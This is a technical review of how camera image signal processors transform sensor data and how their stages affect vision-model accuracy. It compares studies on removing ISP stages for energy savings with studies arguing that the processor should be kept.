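# Image signal processors as a source of variation for vision models: redesign the processor or treat it as a black box

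## What an image signal processor does to sensor data

An image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware and software in a camera that turn raw sensor readings into a finished colour image. Phones, webcams and most other digital cameras contain one, often as a dedicated chip that processes each image within milliseconds. Engineers built ISPs to make photographs that people like, but much of the output now goes to vision models, which are neural networks that identify objects, find pedestrians or match faces. Two ISPs can render the same scene differently enough to change a model's prediction.

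### From light to numbers

A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, each of which turns photons into electric charge. A photodiode registers the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of colour filters over the grid. The usual mosaic is the Bayer pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. Each block of four pixels has one red, two green and one blue filter, so each pixel records only one of the three colours. The filters' response to wavelength also differs with each make and model of sensor (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*), so two phones with different sensors record different values for the same shirt, even before any processing.

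An amplifier then multiplies the signal by a gain that the ISO setting controls, and an analogue-to-digital converter rounds the result to a whole number. A typical phone sensor uses 10 bits, or 1,024 levels, while larger cameras use 12 to 14 bits, or up to 16,384 levels. A photodiode can hold only so much charge, and every pixel that reaches the limit has the same maximum value, so lost detail in an overexposed sky cannot be recovered. The maker chooses the sensor and the bit depth, and the camera's software usually chooses the gain for each shot.

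Noise enters at this point too. Photons arrive at random, so the count fluctuates even under steady light (shot noise), and the readout circuit adds an error of its own (read noise). Shot noise follows a Poisson distribution and read noise is roughly Gaussian. Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues, in *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising*, approximate the two together with one normal distribution for the reading y, given the true signal x:

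y ~ N(x, s·x + r), where s = d·a and r = d²·v

Here d is the digital gain, a is the analogue gain and v is the fixed variance of the readout. The term s·x is the shot noise and r is the read noise. The shot-noise variance is proportional to the signal, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the signal, and the noise is largest relative to the signal in dark areas. If s = 0.001, which is within the range Brooks and colleagues use for their synthetic images, and read noise is ignored, the standard deviation is about 6% of the signal for a pixel at 27% of full scale and about 32% for a pixel at 1%.

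Android has a field that holds the same two coefficients for each colour channel, according to source code hosted by the e Foundation. The calibration procedure in *DNG noise model* (2021) produces one set of coefficients per camera model, so it does not record any variation between phones of the same model.

The ISP first corrects the sensor's readings. Even in complete darkness, a sensor outputs a small positive value called the black level. The ISP subtracts this value and divides by the remaining range, which scales the readings to between 0 and 1. It also fills in defective pixels from their neighbours, using a map made in the factory, and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. The manufacturer's choices in these steps are mostly about calibration. The steps lose little information, although a processor may set faint signals to zero when noise has pushed them below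 the black level.

Denoising often comes next. *MSSIDD* (2024), a benchmark for denoising across sensors, gives the reason: noise has a simple distribution in the sensor readings, and later stages complicate it. A common method, the bilateral filter, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weight of a neighbour is

w = exp(−distance²/h²) × exp(−difference²/k²)

before normalisation, so near pixels of similar brightness count most and a pixel across an edge hardly counts. What goes in is a noisy mosaic and what comes out is a smoother one. Texture as faint as the noise disappears along with it. The maker sets h and k, or an equivalent strength, to taste, and some makers denoise again near the end of the pipeline.

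RAW data are sensor readings before most or all of this processing. Some sensor chips process the signal before it reaches the ISP. *ISP Meets Deep Learning* (da Silva, da Silva and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of OmniVision's OV5647, which has built-in automatic exposure, white balance and black-level calibration. A phone's RAW file may also have already gone through some stages of processing.

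### From numbers to a colour picture

Demosaicing turns the mosaic into a picture with three colour values at every pixel. The sensor measures one of these values, and the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. The simplest method averages the nearest pixels of the missing colour. Better methods give more weight to neighbours that resemble the pixel, which avoids smearing colour across edges. No method recovers detail finer than the mosaic sampled. *FreqAdapt* (Li and Li, 2026) lists false colours and blurred fine patterns among the usual artefacts. Most commercial demosaicing algorithms are proprietary, and many also do some sharpening and denoising.

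White balance scales the colour channels so that a neutral surface looks neutral under the scene's light:

R′ = p·R, G′ = G, B′ = q·B

Choosing p and q is the hard part, because the ISP has to infer the colour of the light from a picture of unknown objects. The old grey-world rule assumes that the scene averages to grey, so it sets p to the mean green value divided by the mean red value, and q to the mean green value divided by the mean blue value. Newer methods use a trained model to estimate the light's colour. The finished file no longer shows what colour the light was, and values that a gain raises above 1 get clipped. The gains also multiply the noise by a different factor in each channel, as *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) points out.

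The balanced values still refer to one sensor's filters. A 3×3 colour matrix M converts them to a standard colour space, usually sRGB, the one that most screens and web images use:

R″ = m₁₁R′ + m₁₂G′ + m₁₃B′
G″ = m₂₁R′ + m₂₂G′ + m₂₃B′
B″ = m₃₁R′ + m₃₂G′ + m₃₃B′

In *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing*, Afifi, Wang and colleagues (2025) write white balance and conversion to the output colour space as one equation, output = M·D·input, with the white-balance gains on the diagonal of D. In their pipeline, M is a blend of matrices calibrated in advance for the camera. The gains determine the blend, so a wrong estimate of the light distorts the colours through both D and M. The matrix M loses only the colours that the output space cannot represent.

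After the conversion, many cameras apply a three-dimensional lookup table that replaces each colour with one the maker prefers, so two companies can buy the same ISP chip and get different pictures from it. Delbracio and colleagues report that groups of "golden eye" experts tune these tables by hand, and that makers may sell one camera with different colour settings in different regions, often more vivid in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

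Tone mapping changes the brightness scale to fit the scene's range into the output image. Its simplest fixed form is gamma compression, a curve that lifts dark values. *Optimizing Image Compression via Joint Learning with Denoising* (2022) gives the exact sRGB version:

output = 12.92·x, if x ≤ 0.0031308
output = 1.055·x^(1/2.4) − 0.055, otherwise

On an output scale of 0 to 255, the sRGB curve gives the first 25 steps to the darkest 1% of the linear range and the last 12 to the brightest 10%. On a 10-bit sensor with a black level of 64, that brightest tenth holds 96 distinct readings, so about eight readings map to each output value, and the differences between them are lost. The curve's slope falls from 12.92 at black to 0.44 at white, so it amplifies noise in the shadows and reduces it in the highlights. Camera makers usually add their own contrast curve. Brooks and colleagues approximate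 it with the S-shaped function 3x² − 2x³, which imitates the response of film.

Sharpening makes up for the blur that the lens, the demosaicing and the denoising have added. Unsharp masking, one of the simplest methods, blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts the copy from the original to isolate the detail, and adds a fraction κ of that detail back:

sharpened = u + κ(u − blurred u)

The maker sets κ and the width of the blur by trial and error. A high κ amplifies noise and surrounds edges with halos that were not in the scene.

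Last, the ISP compresses the picture, usually as an 8-bit JPEG, and may resize it first. JPEG stores fine variation, including both noise and texture, less precisely or drops it. The maker controls how much is lost by choosing the quality setting.

Designers also choose the order of the stages. The table compares a textbook pipeline with three others. The first is a software model of an industry-grade ISP, which Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues built at the chip designer Arm (*ISP4ML*, 2019). The second is the set of hardware blocks that Raspberry Pi (2023) specifies for its small computers, and the third is the processor of a machine-vision camera, described in OpenMV's *The ISP pipeline*.

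| Pipeline | Main stages, in the order listed |
|---|---|
| Delbracio and colleagues, typical camera | black level, demosaicing, white balance, colour conversion, colour tables, tone mapping, denoising, gamma, JPEG |
| Hansen and colleagues, software model | denoising, black level, white balance, tone mapping, demosaicing, colour matrix, gamma |
| Raspberry Pi, hardware | denoising, black level, white balance, tone mapping, demosaicing, colour matrix, sharpening, gamma |
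| OpenMV, machine vision | white balance, demosaicing, colour matrix, gamma, scaling |

Swapping two stages generally changes the result. For example, multiplying by the gains and then by the colour matrix gives different colours from the reverse order. *Camera-Aware Multi-Resolution Analysis (CAMRA) for Raw Sensor Data Compression* (2017) uses the reverse order in its list of the bare minimum steps. Real products are more complicated than any row of the table. In *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017) write that a modern ISP can have hundreds of proprietary stages.

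### One pixel through two processors

An invented example shows how a small difference in processing can change a picture. After demosaicing, a 10-bit sensor with a black level of 64 gives values of R 200, G 320 and B 180 at one pixel. Two processors, A and B, each subtract 64 and divide by 1023 − 64 = 959. They differ only in their estimates of the light's colour, which lead A to apply gains of (1.9, 1, 2.1) and B to apply gains of (1.6, 1, 2.4). Each then applies the sRGB curve and multiplies by 255. Neither uses a colour matrix yet.

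| Step | Processor A (R, G, B) | Processor B (R, G, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 200, 320, 180 | 200, 320, 180 |
| After black level and scaling | 0.142, 0.267, 0.121 | 0.142, 0.267, 0.121 |
| After white balance | 0.269, 0.267, 0.254 | 0.227, 0.267, 0.290 |
| After the sRGB curve | 142, 141, 138 | 131, 141, 147 |

Processor A produces a nearly neutral grey and processor B a bluish one. The pixel value alone is not enough to tell which is right, because the object could be grey or pale blue. Gains of 1.88 and 2.21 would make the pixel exactly neutral, which would be correct only if the object were grey.

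A colour matrix typically widens the gap, because it subtracts part of each channel from the others. For example, both processors could apply the same invented matrix, with rows (1.6, −0.5, −0.1), (−0.2, 1.5, −0.3) and (0, −0.5, 1.5). Each row adds up to 1, so greys stay grey. The outputs become (142, 142, 136) and (124, 141, 149), and the difference in red grows from 11 steps to 18. A difference in gains shifts nearly every pixel the same way, so it does not average out over a region as noise partly would.

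### Stages that depend on the scene

Some ISP stages change little or not at all from shot to shot, including the black level, the map of defective pixels, the demosaicing rule and the sRGB curve. Other stages take their settings from the picture itself, so a developer can't simply measure the ISP once for each phone model and correct for it. *POS-ISP* (2026) describes the conventional arrangement as a fixed sequence of modules whose parameters adapt to each image. White balance works this way. Under the grey-world rule, a red bus entering the frame lowers the red gain for everything else in the scene.

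Automatic exposure acts before the sensor records the image. It measures the brightness of the scene and sets the gain and exposure time. Brooks and colleagues call the algorithms proprietary black boxes that are hard to reverse-engineer for any single image. On phones, the exposure can depend on movement as well as light. Google's Night Sight mode predicts motion just before the shutter press and allows exposures of more than 300 milliseconds per frame if little is moving, while an ordinary shot that shares its frames with the viewfinder has to stay below about 66 milliseconds. The same room can therefore be exposed differently depending on how steadily the phone is held. Most phones have had a fixed aperture, so the software could adjust only gain and exposure time. The main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple (2026) announced in September, has a variable aperture. According to the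 reporting quoted by Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, it has four positions and the Camera app can choose between them automatically. Aperture affects how much of the background is sharp, so the software's choice can now change background sharpness too.

Local tone mapping gives different parts of a picture different brightness curves, to keep detail in a dark doorway and a bright street at once. Afifi and colleagues use the curve

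f(x) = x^a / (x^a + (c·(1 − x))^b)

and let a small network predict a coarse grid of values for a, b and c across the image. With a = b = c = 1 the curve leaves x alone. With c = 1 and invented exponents, an input of 0.25 comes out as 0.10 where a = b = 2, and as 0.37 where a = b = 0.5. Two pixels with identical readings can thus end up far apart, and a brighter reading can even end up darker than a dimmer one elsewhere in the frame. No single curve per phone can undo this.

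Phones also rarely rely on one exposure. They align and merge a burst of frames, typically 2 to 8 according to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), to handle low light, capture a wide range of brightness or record finer detail. Averaging n frames of a still scene divides the noise by √n, or about 2.8 for eight frames. Moving objects spoil the average, so the software decides how much to merge in each tile. HDR+, which Google introduced on its Nexus and Pixel phones, compares each tile with the same tile in a reference frame. It merges the two fully where noise would explain the difference, and falls back on the reference where the difference is much larger. A passing cyclist may therefore keep the noise of a single frame while the wall behind has several times less. HDR+ works on Bayer data and outputs a merged Bayer frame, so a phone's "RAW" image can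 already be processed.

The newest phones use neural networks for some stages of the processing. In its September 2025 announcement of the iPhone 17 Pro, carried by Business Wire, Apple says that more machine learning in the image pipeline improves detail, reduces noise and makes colour more accurate. The phone also introduces a picture style that brightens skin tones. Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications* list Photonic Engine, Deep Fusion and Smart HDR 5, but these product names reveal little about the underlying operations.

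The modular pipeline from Afifi and colleagues at Samsung's AI Center in Toronto illustrates what such stages can do, though it is a research system and may not match any phone on sale. A network denoises the RAW image. Five operators then adjust overall brightness, global tone, local tone, colour and gamma, using settings that small networks with about 200,000 parameters in total predict for each image. Loading different weights produces a different picture style from the same RAW file. The denoiser's training targets came from the AI denoiser in the photo editor Adobe Lightroom, so one company's processing can carry over into another's without outsiders knowing.

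An option on the iPhone 18 Pro lets ordinary users see how a finished photo differs from what the sensor captured. Apple Security Research describes Apple Reference Image as an opt-in mode that produces a timestamped picture faithful to what the sensor captured. The phone signs the sensor data, and Apple's servers develop them into an image that nobody can alter afterwards. TechSpot reports that users can compare this image with their normal copy of the photo to check for changes. The mode is meant to prove authenticity, but it also means that one press of the shutter now produces two finished pictures that are processed differently.

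### Why training images have already passed through unknown processors

Vision models learn mostly from photographs that were already processed before anyone labelled them. ImageNet and COCO, two widely used public datasets, consist of 8-bit colour images because cameras save JPEGs by default, people upload those files, and the datasets' creators collected what was online. Hansen and colleagues note that the original RAW data are missing and that the images come from a range of unknown sensors and ISPs.

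Most groups can't afford to collect RAW images to replace existing datasets of finished photographs at a similar size. The RAW detection sets that Li and Li use contain 2,230, 7,200 and 7,785 images, while Brooks and colleagues could start from a million finished photographs from Flickr. Researchers who need RAW data in bulk therefore often run the pipeline backwards by undoing the tone curve, gamma, colour matrix and gains, removing two of the three colours at each pixel and adding noise.

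Inverting the processor's stages can recover RAW data fairly accurately. Buckler and colleagues reconstructed the RAW version of a colour-chart photograph with an average pixel error of about 1%. The result is still an approximation because the finished file lacks some of the information that the inversion needs. Hansen and colleagues identify three stages that nobody can invert perfectly: denoising, which destroys the original noise, and white balance and tone mapping, which rely on statistics of the original image that are no longer available. The original camera's gains are usually unknown as well, so Brooks and colleagues sample plausible values at random.

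A model trained on such a collection has learned from images produced by a mixture of processors that nobody chose or recorded. This probably makes it somewhat tolerant of differences between processors. But the collection cannot include processing developed after it was assembled. ImageNet's standard training set dates from 2012 and COCO from 2014, long before the learned processing stages in current phones.

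Developers have dealt with variation between image signal processors (ISPs) in two ways. Some change the ISP by dropping stages, retuning its settings or training the processing together with the network, all of which require control over the camera. Others, including most phone app developers, don't have that control, so they adapt the model so that its outputs remain reliable whichever processor produced the image.

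## Which processing stages networks need and what dropping the rest saves

In *Ultra-low-power image signal processor for smart camera applications*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2015) point out that the sensor and the ISP use more energy than any other part of a smart camera. They suspected that a picture's visual quality has little to do with how accurately an algorithm detects objects in it, so they made minor changes to an existing ISP to reduce its energy use during object detection. The changed ISP used 33% less energy, and face-detection accuracy fell by only 3%. The study covered one task on one ISP, so it didn't establish which stages vision algorithms need in general.

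### Removing stages one at a time

To find out, Buckler and colleagues needed large sets of labelled images like those a camera with fewer processing stages would produce. They simulated these from existing photographs with the Configurable & Reversible Imaging Pipeline (CRIP). CRIP uses a published model of a Nikon D7000 to reverse the processing, then reapplies only the stages the user selects. An 8-bit photograph no longer contains the 12 bits that the sensor recorded, so the results only cover precisions of 8 bits or fewer.

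The simulated ISP has six stages: denoising, demosaicing, colour transformation (including white balance), gamut mapping, gamma compression and JPEG. Gamut mapping replaces colours the output cannot represent with ones it can. The simulator leaves out automatic exposure, burst merging and local tone mapping, which are among the stages that vary most from scene to scene.

Five of the eight test algorithms are neural networks. LeNet, ResNet20 and ResNet44 classify 32×32-pixel images from CIFAR-10, Faster R-CNN detects objects, and OpenFace identifies faces. The other three are older methods with hand-designed rules. Farneback's algorithm estimates how each point moves between two frames (optical flow), SGBM estimates depth from a pair of cameras (stereo matching), and OpenMVG reconstructs a scene in 3D from many photographs. Buckler and colleagues converted the training and test images for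 every pipeline and continued training each network on the converted images. Testing every combination of stages would have taken too long, so they switched off one stage at a time, then switched on one at a time, and finally tried the most promising combinations.

| Algorithm | Error with original images | Change to the pipeline | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44 | 6.3% | no gamut mapping | 6.6% |
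| ResNet44 | 6.3% | only demosaicing and gamma compression | 7.2% |
| OpenMVG | 0.408 | no colour transformation | 0.445 |
| OpenMVG | 0.408 | no gamma compression | no usable output |
| Farneback | 0.227 | no demosaicing | 0.448 |
| SGBM | 0.245 | no denoising | 0.425 |
| SGBM | 0.245 | only demosaicing and gamma compression | 0.33 |
| SGBM | 0.245 | the same two stages plus denoising | 0.25 |

Demosaicing and gamma compression mattered most, and the colour stages hardly mattered. Without gamma compression, most values crowd together at the dark end of the scale, where features are harder to detect. Without demosaicing, the Bayer pattern looks like fine texture, which interferes with hand-designed feature detectors. The CIFAR-10 networks also depend on demosaicing, probably more than they would at a realistic resolution, because a 32×32-pixel image has little colour information to spare.

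Stereo matching was the only algorithm that also needed denoising. It did better with just two stages (0.33) than with every stage except denoising (0.425), possibly because the gains in the colour stages amplify any noise left in the image.

Some of the small differences are probably random variation between training runs. OpenFace had a lower error rate without gamut mapping (7.9%) or without gamma compression (8.13%) than with the original images (8.65%). But when Buckler and colleagues trained the baseline ten times, its error ranged from 8.22% to 10.35%. The 0.3 points that ResNet44 lost without gamut mapping could easily be the same kind of variation.

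### Moving two stages into the sensor

If only two stages matter and the sensor can imitate both, a phone can turn off its ISP whenever only a vision algorithm will use the image. Buckler and colleagues therefore propose a sensor with two modes, one for photography and one for vision.

In vision mode, subsampling replaces demosaicing. The sensor reads each 2×2 block of the Bayer pattern as a single colour pixel, using the red value, the blue value and one of the greens, and cuts power to the other green pixel. The picture has a quarter as many pixels, but each has three measured colours, so nothing needs interpolation. The switch hurt Farneback's algorithm most, raising its error from 0.332 to 0.375. Two simple forms of interpolation did about as well as subsampling, so the algorithms seem to need the three-colour format more than careful interpolation.

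Recent evidence on demosaicing is consistent with this. In *Dem2TA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran five published demosaicing networks, put their outputs through the same fixed colour and gamma stages, and fed the results to MobileSAM without retraining it. MobileSAM is a small network that outlines an object when given a box around it. The worst demosaicer had about twice the squared pixel error of the best, but the overlap between MobileSAM's outlines and the true ones stayed between 76.89% and 76.92%.

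A logarithmic analogue-to-digital converter replaces gamma compression by compressing the brightness scale as the sensor digitises the signal. A linear converter with 5 bits divides the brightness range into 32 equal steps, so everything darker than about 3% of full scale gets the same value. A logarithmic converter spaces its levels by a constant ratio. If its 32 levels span a factor of 4,096, for example, each is about 30% brighter than the one below, and roughly 19 of them lie in that darkest 3%.

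The logarithmic converter outperformed the linear one at every precision and for every algorithm. Farneback's error was 0.54 with 8 linear bits and 0.33 with 8 logarithmic bits, and even 2 logarithmic bits (0.38) beat 8 linear ones. Going from 8 to 5 logarithmic bits raised ResNet20's error only from 8.2% to 8.42%, and OpenMVG's from 0.454 to 0.474. Five bits were enough for every algorithm, and 3 or 4 were enough for some. Buckler and colleagues also tried fitting the levels to the measured distribution of brightness, so that each level occurs equally often. Four bits were then usually enough, but the team knew of no practical circuit for arbitrary levels.

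The sensor could also read fewer pixels, since many networks accept only about 256×256. To test this, Buckler and colleagues collected about 15,000 larger ImageNet images of the CIFAR-10 classes. Reading at a quarter of the resolution raised the error of the three classifiers by 1.3 to 2 points.

### Where the 75% saving comes from

Buckler and colleagues estimate that vision mode saves about 75% of the energy of the imaging pipeline, meaning the sensor and the ISP together. The derivation is short. If the sensor uses energy S and the ISP uses energy I, then

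photography mode = S + I
vision mode = S/2 + 0
saving = 1 − (S/2)/(S + I)

With S = I the saving is 75%.

The S/2 comes from the converters, which account for about half of a sensor's energy. Buckler and colleagues calculated the expected energy of one conversion as

E = Σ pₘ·eₘ

where pₘ is the probability that a reading falls on level m and eₘ is the energy of a conversion that ends there. They took the probabilities from simulated RAW images and the energies from a simple simulation of the capacitors in the converter. The 5-bit logarithmic converter came out at 99.95% less energy than a 12-bit linear one. A saving of that size is plausible, since each extra bit roughly doubles a linear converter's energy and seven fewer bits alone would divide it by 128. For practical purposes the converters' half of the sensor's energy disappears.

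The assumption that S = I holds less closely. Buckler and colleagues cite sensors that use 137 to 339 mW and ISPs that use 130 to 250 mW. Pairing the highest-power sensor with the lowest-power ISP gives a saving of 64%, and the opposite pairing gives 82%. The ISP figures have not changed much since. *Leveraging Motion Estimation for Efficient Bayer-Domain Video Convolutional Networks* (Wang, Wen and Han, 2025) lists published values of 89 to 250 mW.

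The estimate omits the circuits that switch parts of the sensor off, the extra circuitry for routing signals, the converter's control logic and the communication between chips. Including communication could raise or lower the estimate, because vision mode sends its data uncompressed but also turns four 12-bit readings (48 bits) into three 5-bit values (15 bits). Nobody had built the sensor, so all of these results come from simulation and arithmetic.

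The estimate also excludes the vision network's power use. Buckler and colleagues mention two neural-network chips that use 204 and 590 mW. If the sensor and the ISP use 200 mW each, vision mode saves 300 of their combined 400 mW, but only about 50% of the total with the 204 mW chip and 30% with the 590 mW chip.

An ordinary ISP that skips only denoising may also achieve much of the energy saving, without a new sensor. No published figures showed how an ISP's energy divides among its stages, so Buckler and colleagues ran a software version of each stage on a desktop processor and counted instructions. Denoising accounted for over 99% of them, and demosaicing and tone mapping together for about 0.2%. If hardware had similar proportions, skipping denoising would save nearly as much as switching off the ISP. The proportions in hardware could well be different, though, because the denoiser in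 this test, non-local means, compares each patch of the image with many others and so needs an unusual amount of computation. ISP makers can choose much simpler filters.

### The case for keeping the processor

Hansen and colleagues recommended the opposite. Their employer, Arm, sells an ISP for driver-assistance systems. They simulated RAW images from ImageNet, a much harder dataset than CIFAR-10. Like CRIP, their simulation inverts finished photographs, but it also imitates scenes with a high dynamic range (a large ratio between the brightest and darkest parts) by stretching the brightness range, simulating three exposures and merging them. Most of its settings come from measurements of a Sony IMX290 sensor. They then trained one set of networks on the simulated RAW images and another on the same images after ISP processing.

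MobileNets, a family of small networks for phones and similar devices, were on average 7.0 percentage points more accurate when trained on ISP output than on RAW images, and the smallest ones gained the most. The advantage was smaller for the much larger ResNet-50 (3.6 points) and ResNet-101 (2.3 points). Large networks can apparently learn to do some of the ISP's processing themselves.

Part of the gap could come from the training method, which earlier researchers had tuned for finished colour images. Training on RAW data was unstable until Hansen and colleagues changed one setting of batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network. They tried other changes, but these brought no further gains. They also left out random cropping and flipping for both RAW and colour images, because these would disturb the Bayer pattern.

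Next they switched on only some of the stages. Subtracting the black level and applying tone mapping raised accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the full ISP. They attribute the gain to tone mapping, since subtracting the black level only shifts every value by the same amount. White balance, demosaicing, colour correction and gamma compression together added the remaining 1.2 points. Denoising raised accuracy by 0.27 points on RAW images and 0.09 on fully processed ones, which is within the normal variation between models, and in several cases it reduced accuracy. The denoiser was a conventional filter, so the result may not apply to one trained together with the network.

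Hansen and colleagues found that demosaicing mattered much less than Buckler and colleagues reported. They fed the mosaic to the network as one plane, as three colour planes with zeros in the gaps, and as four half-size planes, and found almost no difference. The first layer of their networks moves across the image two pixels at a time, so each weight is always applied to pixels of the same filter colour. That probably makes the Bayer pattern easy to learn.

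### Why the brightness scale matters

Hansen and colleagues explain the benefit of tone mapping by the shape of the histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness. In their simulated RAW images, nearly all pixels are close to black and a few are extremely bright. These images had a skew, or lopsidedness, of 7.85 (a symmetric distribution has a skew of zero) and a kurtosis of 95.80. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from rare extreme values. Tone mapping brought both close to the values for finished pictures.

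To test whether the shape alone can do harm, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images after changing every pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

f(x) = xⁿ

Raising each pixel value to the power n leaves the image unchanged at n = 1. At n = 10, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.001 and a bright 0.9 becomes 0.35, so nearly the whole image turns dark. Taking the nth root restores the original apart from tiny rounding errors, so lost information cannot explain a drop in accuracy. Hansen and colleagues raised n from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.5 and trained five networks at each value. Accuracy was on average 3.7 points lower at n = 10 than at n = 1.

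This is good evidence that a skewed scale makes learning harder, but it is less certain how much skew explains for an ordinary camera. An exponent of about 2.2 roughly undoes gamma compression, so n = 10 is far more extreme than ordinary linear sensor data. Hansen and colleagues' simulated RAW images were even more skewed than the n = 10 images, which had a skew of 3.67 and a kurtosis of 13.28, but much of that extra skew comes from the high dynamic range they simulated. The histogram account therefore fits a car camera facing a tunnel exit better than a phone in an evenly lit office.

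They also checked the simulation against 4,000 real RAW images of 50 objects under varied lighting and exposure. According to the text, the full ISP improved accuracy by 5.0 points and tone mapping by 3.1, but the detailed results in the appendix do not match these numbers. There, the average top-1 accuracy of the four MobileNets rose from 6.4% to 9.2% with the full ISP, a gain of 2.8 points, while tone mapping raised it by 1.2 points. One of the four networks was more accurate on RAW images (9.5%) than with the full ISP (8.65%).

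Even the best combination of network and processing got only 15% of the images right, which Hansen and colleagues attribute to heavier noise and worse lighting than in ImageNet. With accuracy this low, the check only weakly supports the direction of the effect, and we can't infer much from it about the size of the ISP's benefit in practice.

### Two ways of counting the cost

Although their recommendations differ, both teams found that networks do better with a compressed brightness scale and hardly benefit from conventional denoising. They disagree mainly about where to compress the scale. Buckler and colleagues would do it in the sensor's converter, and Hansen and colleagues would do it in the ISP.

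This is because the two studies make different comparisons. Buckler and colleagues compare the ISP's power use with the sensor's, and by that measure the ISP uses a lot. Hansen and colleagues add the ISP's arithmetic to the network's and look for the smallest total that reaches a given accuracy. An ISP performs about 1,000 operations per pixel, or some 50 million for a 224×224 image, and they conclude that this is much less than the computation added by enlarging the network to make up for the missing processing. They also count memory traffic, assuming the worst case, in which the ISP has to fetch the image from main memory. With the ISP, a network also lost less accuracy when they tested it on images from a different sensor.

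The ISP's share of the total computation depends on the size of the network. One segmentation network in the experiments by Wang and colleagues needs about 749 billion operations for a street scene of about 2 million pixels. An ISP that uses 1,000 operations per pixel would add only 0.3%. *Smart Video Capsule Endoscopy* (Bause, Werner and colleagues, 2025) presents a tiny network, designed for a camera pill, that needs about 5.7 million operations per image. At the same rate per pixel, a full ISP for the pill's 320×320 camera would need about 102 million operations, or 18 times as many as the network.

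The saving also depends on resolution. A phone's ISP normally processes the whole frame before any software shrinks it for a network, and a 12-megapixel frame takes about 12 billion operations, compared with 50 million for a frame already shrunk. But an operation in a dedicated ISP usually needs less energy than one on a general-purpose processor. Neither team measured a complete working system, so neither established how much energy a real product would save.

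A third option is to keep the ISP but design it for machine vision. *VisionISP* (2019) does this and reports better object detection in a driving setting.

Later experiments disagree about whether a network needs the compressed scale once it has trained on RAW data. In *Enabling ISP-less Low-Power Computer Vision*, Datta, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a learned inverse of the ISP to convert finished photographs into linear RAW data, with no gamma compression or white balance. A small network trained on these data detected whether a person was in the picture with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the same network with a full ISP. In object detection on COCO, a Faster R-CNN had a mean average precision (a standard score out of 100 for detectors) of 42.8 on demosaiced linear images, compared with 41.0 with the full ISP.

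Chen and colleagues also used simulated RAW versions of COCO but got the opposite result. They trained a demosaicing network and a RetinaNet detector together, so the detector could adapt to linear images, and average precision was 26.4. Adding fixed white balance, colour correction and gamma compression raised it to 31.3. For outlining objects, the same stages added only 0.4 points. The two teams used different detectors, simulations and training procedures, any of which could explain the disagreement. The gain also comes from three stages combined, so it can't be credited to gamma compression alone.

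Tone mapping probably matters most in dark scenes. *Dark-ISP* (2025) compares brightness curves on low-light photographs. A fixed gamma curve gave a detection score of 66.4, and letting training choose the exponent raised it to 68.0. *AdaptiveISP* (2024), which also uses low-light images, found tone mapping important and denoising not crucial. It needed only two or three stages for its best detection results. Researchers who test on well-lit scenes can therefore reasonably conclude that networks don't need tone mapping, even though tests on dark or high-contrast scenes show the opposite.

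### What happens to a model that nobody retrains

Buckler et al. and Hansen et al. both trained their networks separately for each pipeline. Their results show what a network can learn from a given kind of image, but not how a fixed model, such as an app developer's finished one, performs when the processing changes.

Datta and colleagues tested both. The table shows their results from training the person-detecting network on increasingly processed images and always testing it on the same kind of RAW data.

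| Processing of the training images | Accuracy on RAW data |
|---|---|
| conventional demosaicing only | 88.8% |
| demosaicing and white balance | 86.5% |
| demosaicing, white balance and gamma compression | 82.7% |
| full ISP | 82.0% |

The full-ISP network scored 89.3% on the images it was made for, so switching off the ISP without retraining lowered its score by about 7 points. White balance accounts for about 2.4 points of the decline shown in the table, gamma compression for 3.8 and everything else for 0.7. Changing a stage can therefore harm a fixed model even when a network retrained without that stage would lose little. White balance is the clearest example, since it hardly mattered to the networks that Buckler and colleagues retrained.

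The same happened in object detection. The Faster R-CNN's score fell from 41.0 to 33.8 when Datta and colleagues gave it RAW images without retraining, and the drop was largest for small objects. Detectors trained on finished pictures almost stopped working on PASCALRAW, a set of real RAW photographs, where a YOLOv3 detector scored 2.7 out of 100. Training on simulated RAW data raised this to 13.4, and 30 real labelled examples of each object class raised it to 20.8. That is still poor, so simulated RAW data evidently did not prepare the detector well for real RAW photographs.

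### What low-power vision hardware does now

The newest low-power designs often leave out the ISP, but most of their savings come from elsewhere.

The camera pill is the closest to what Buckler and colleagues had in mind. A patient swallows it, and its battery may run out before it has passed through the gut. Doctors mostly want pictures of the small intestine, so Bause and colleagues run a network inside the pill that works directly on Bayer images and recognises which organ the pill is in. For a MobileNetV3, going from colour to Bayer images lowered accuracy from 97.14% to 96.20%. The F1 score, which gives rare organs more weight, fell further, from 90.9 to 88.1. The much smaller network meant for the pill reached 93.06% accuracy when combined with a statistical model of the pill's route. In simulations, the chip used 5.31 µJ per image.

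The pill saves about 90% of its energy before it reaches the small intestine, mainly because it takes fewer pictures and does not transmit them. Capturing images then uses the most energy in the processing chain. The experiment provides little evidence about dropping tone mapping, because Bause and colleagues made their Bayer images by keeping one colour value per pixel of finished pictures, which had presumably been through a tone curve already. Training on Bayer data does not always work this well. They cite an earlier network for recognising hand postures that scored 98% with demosaicing and less than 25% without.

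Wang and colleagues removed the ISP from a video system. On their prototype, this saved 11.1 ms of processing per frame. It also cut transmission time from 12.6 to 5.4 ms, because a Bayer frame holds a third as many values as a colour frame. The segmentation network scored 69.0 on Cityscapes street scenes with either Bayer or colour input. Their Bayer data came from Invertible-ISP, which may be the invertible network that Datta and colleagues describe. The standard version of that network outputs data with white balance and gamma compression already applied, so this test may not have used linear data either. They compared results on real Bayer video only by eye.

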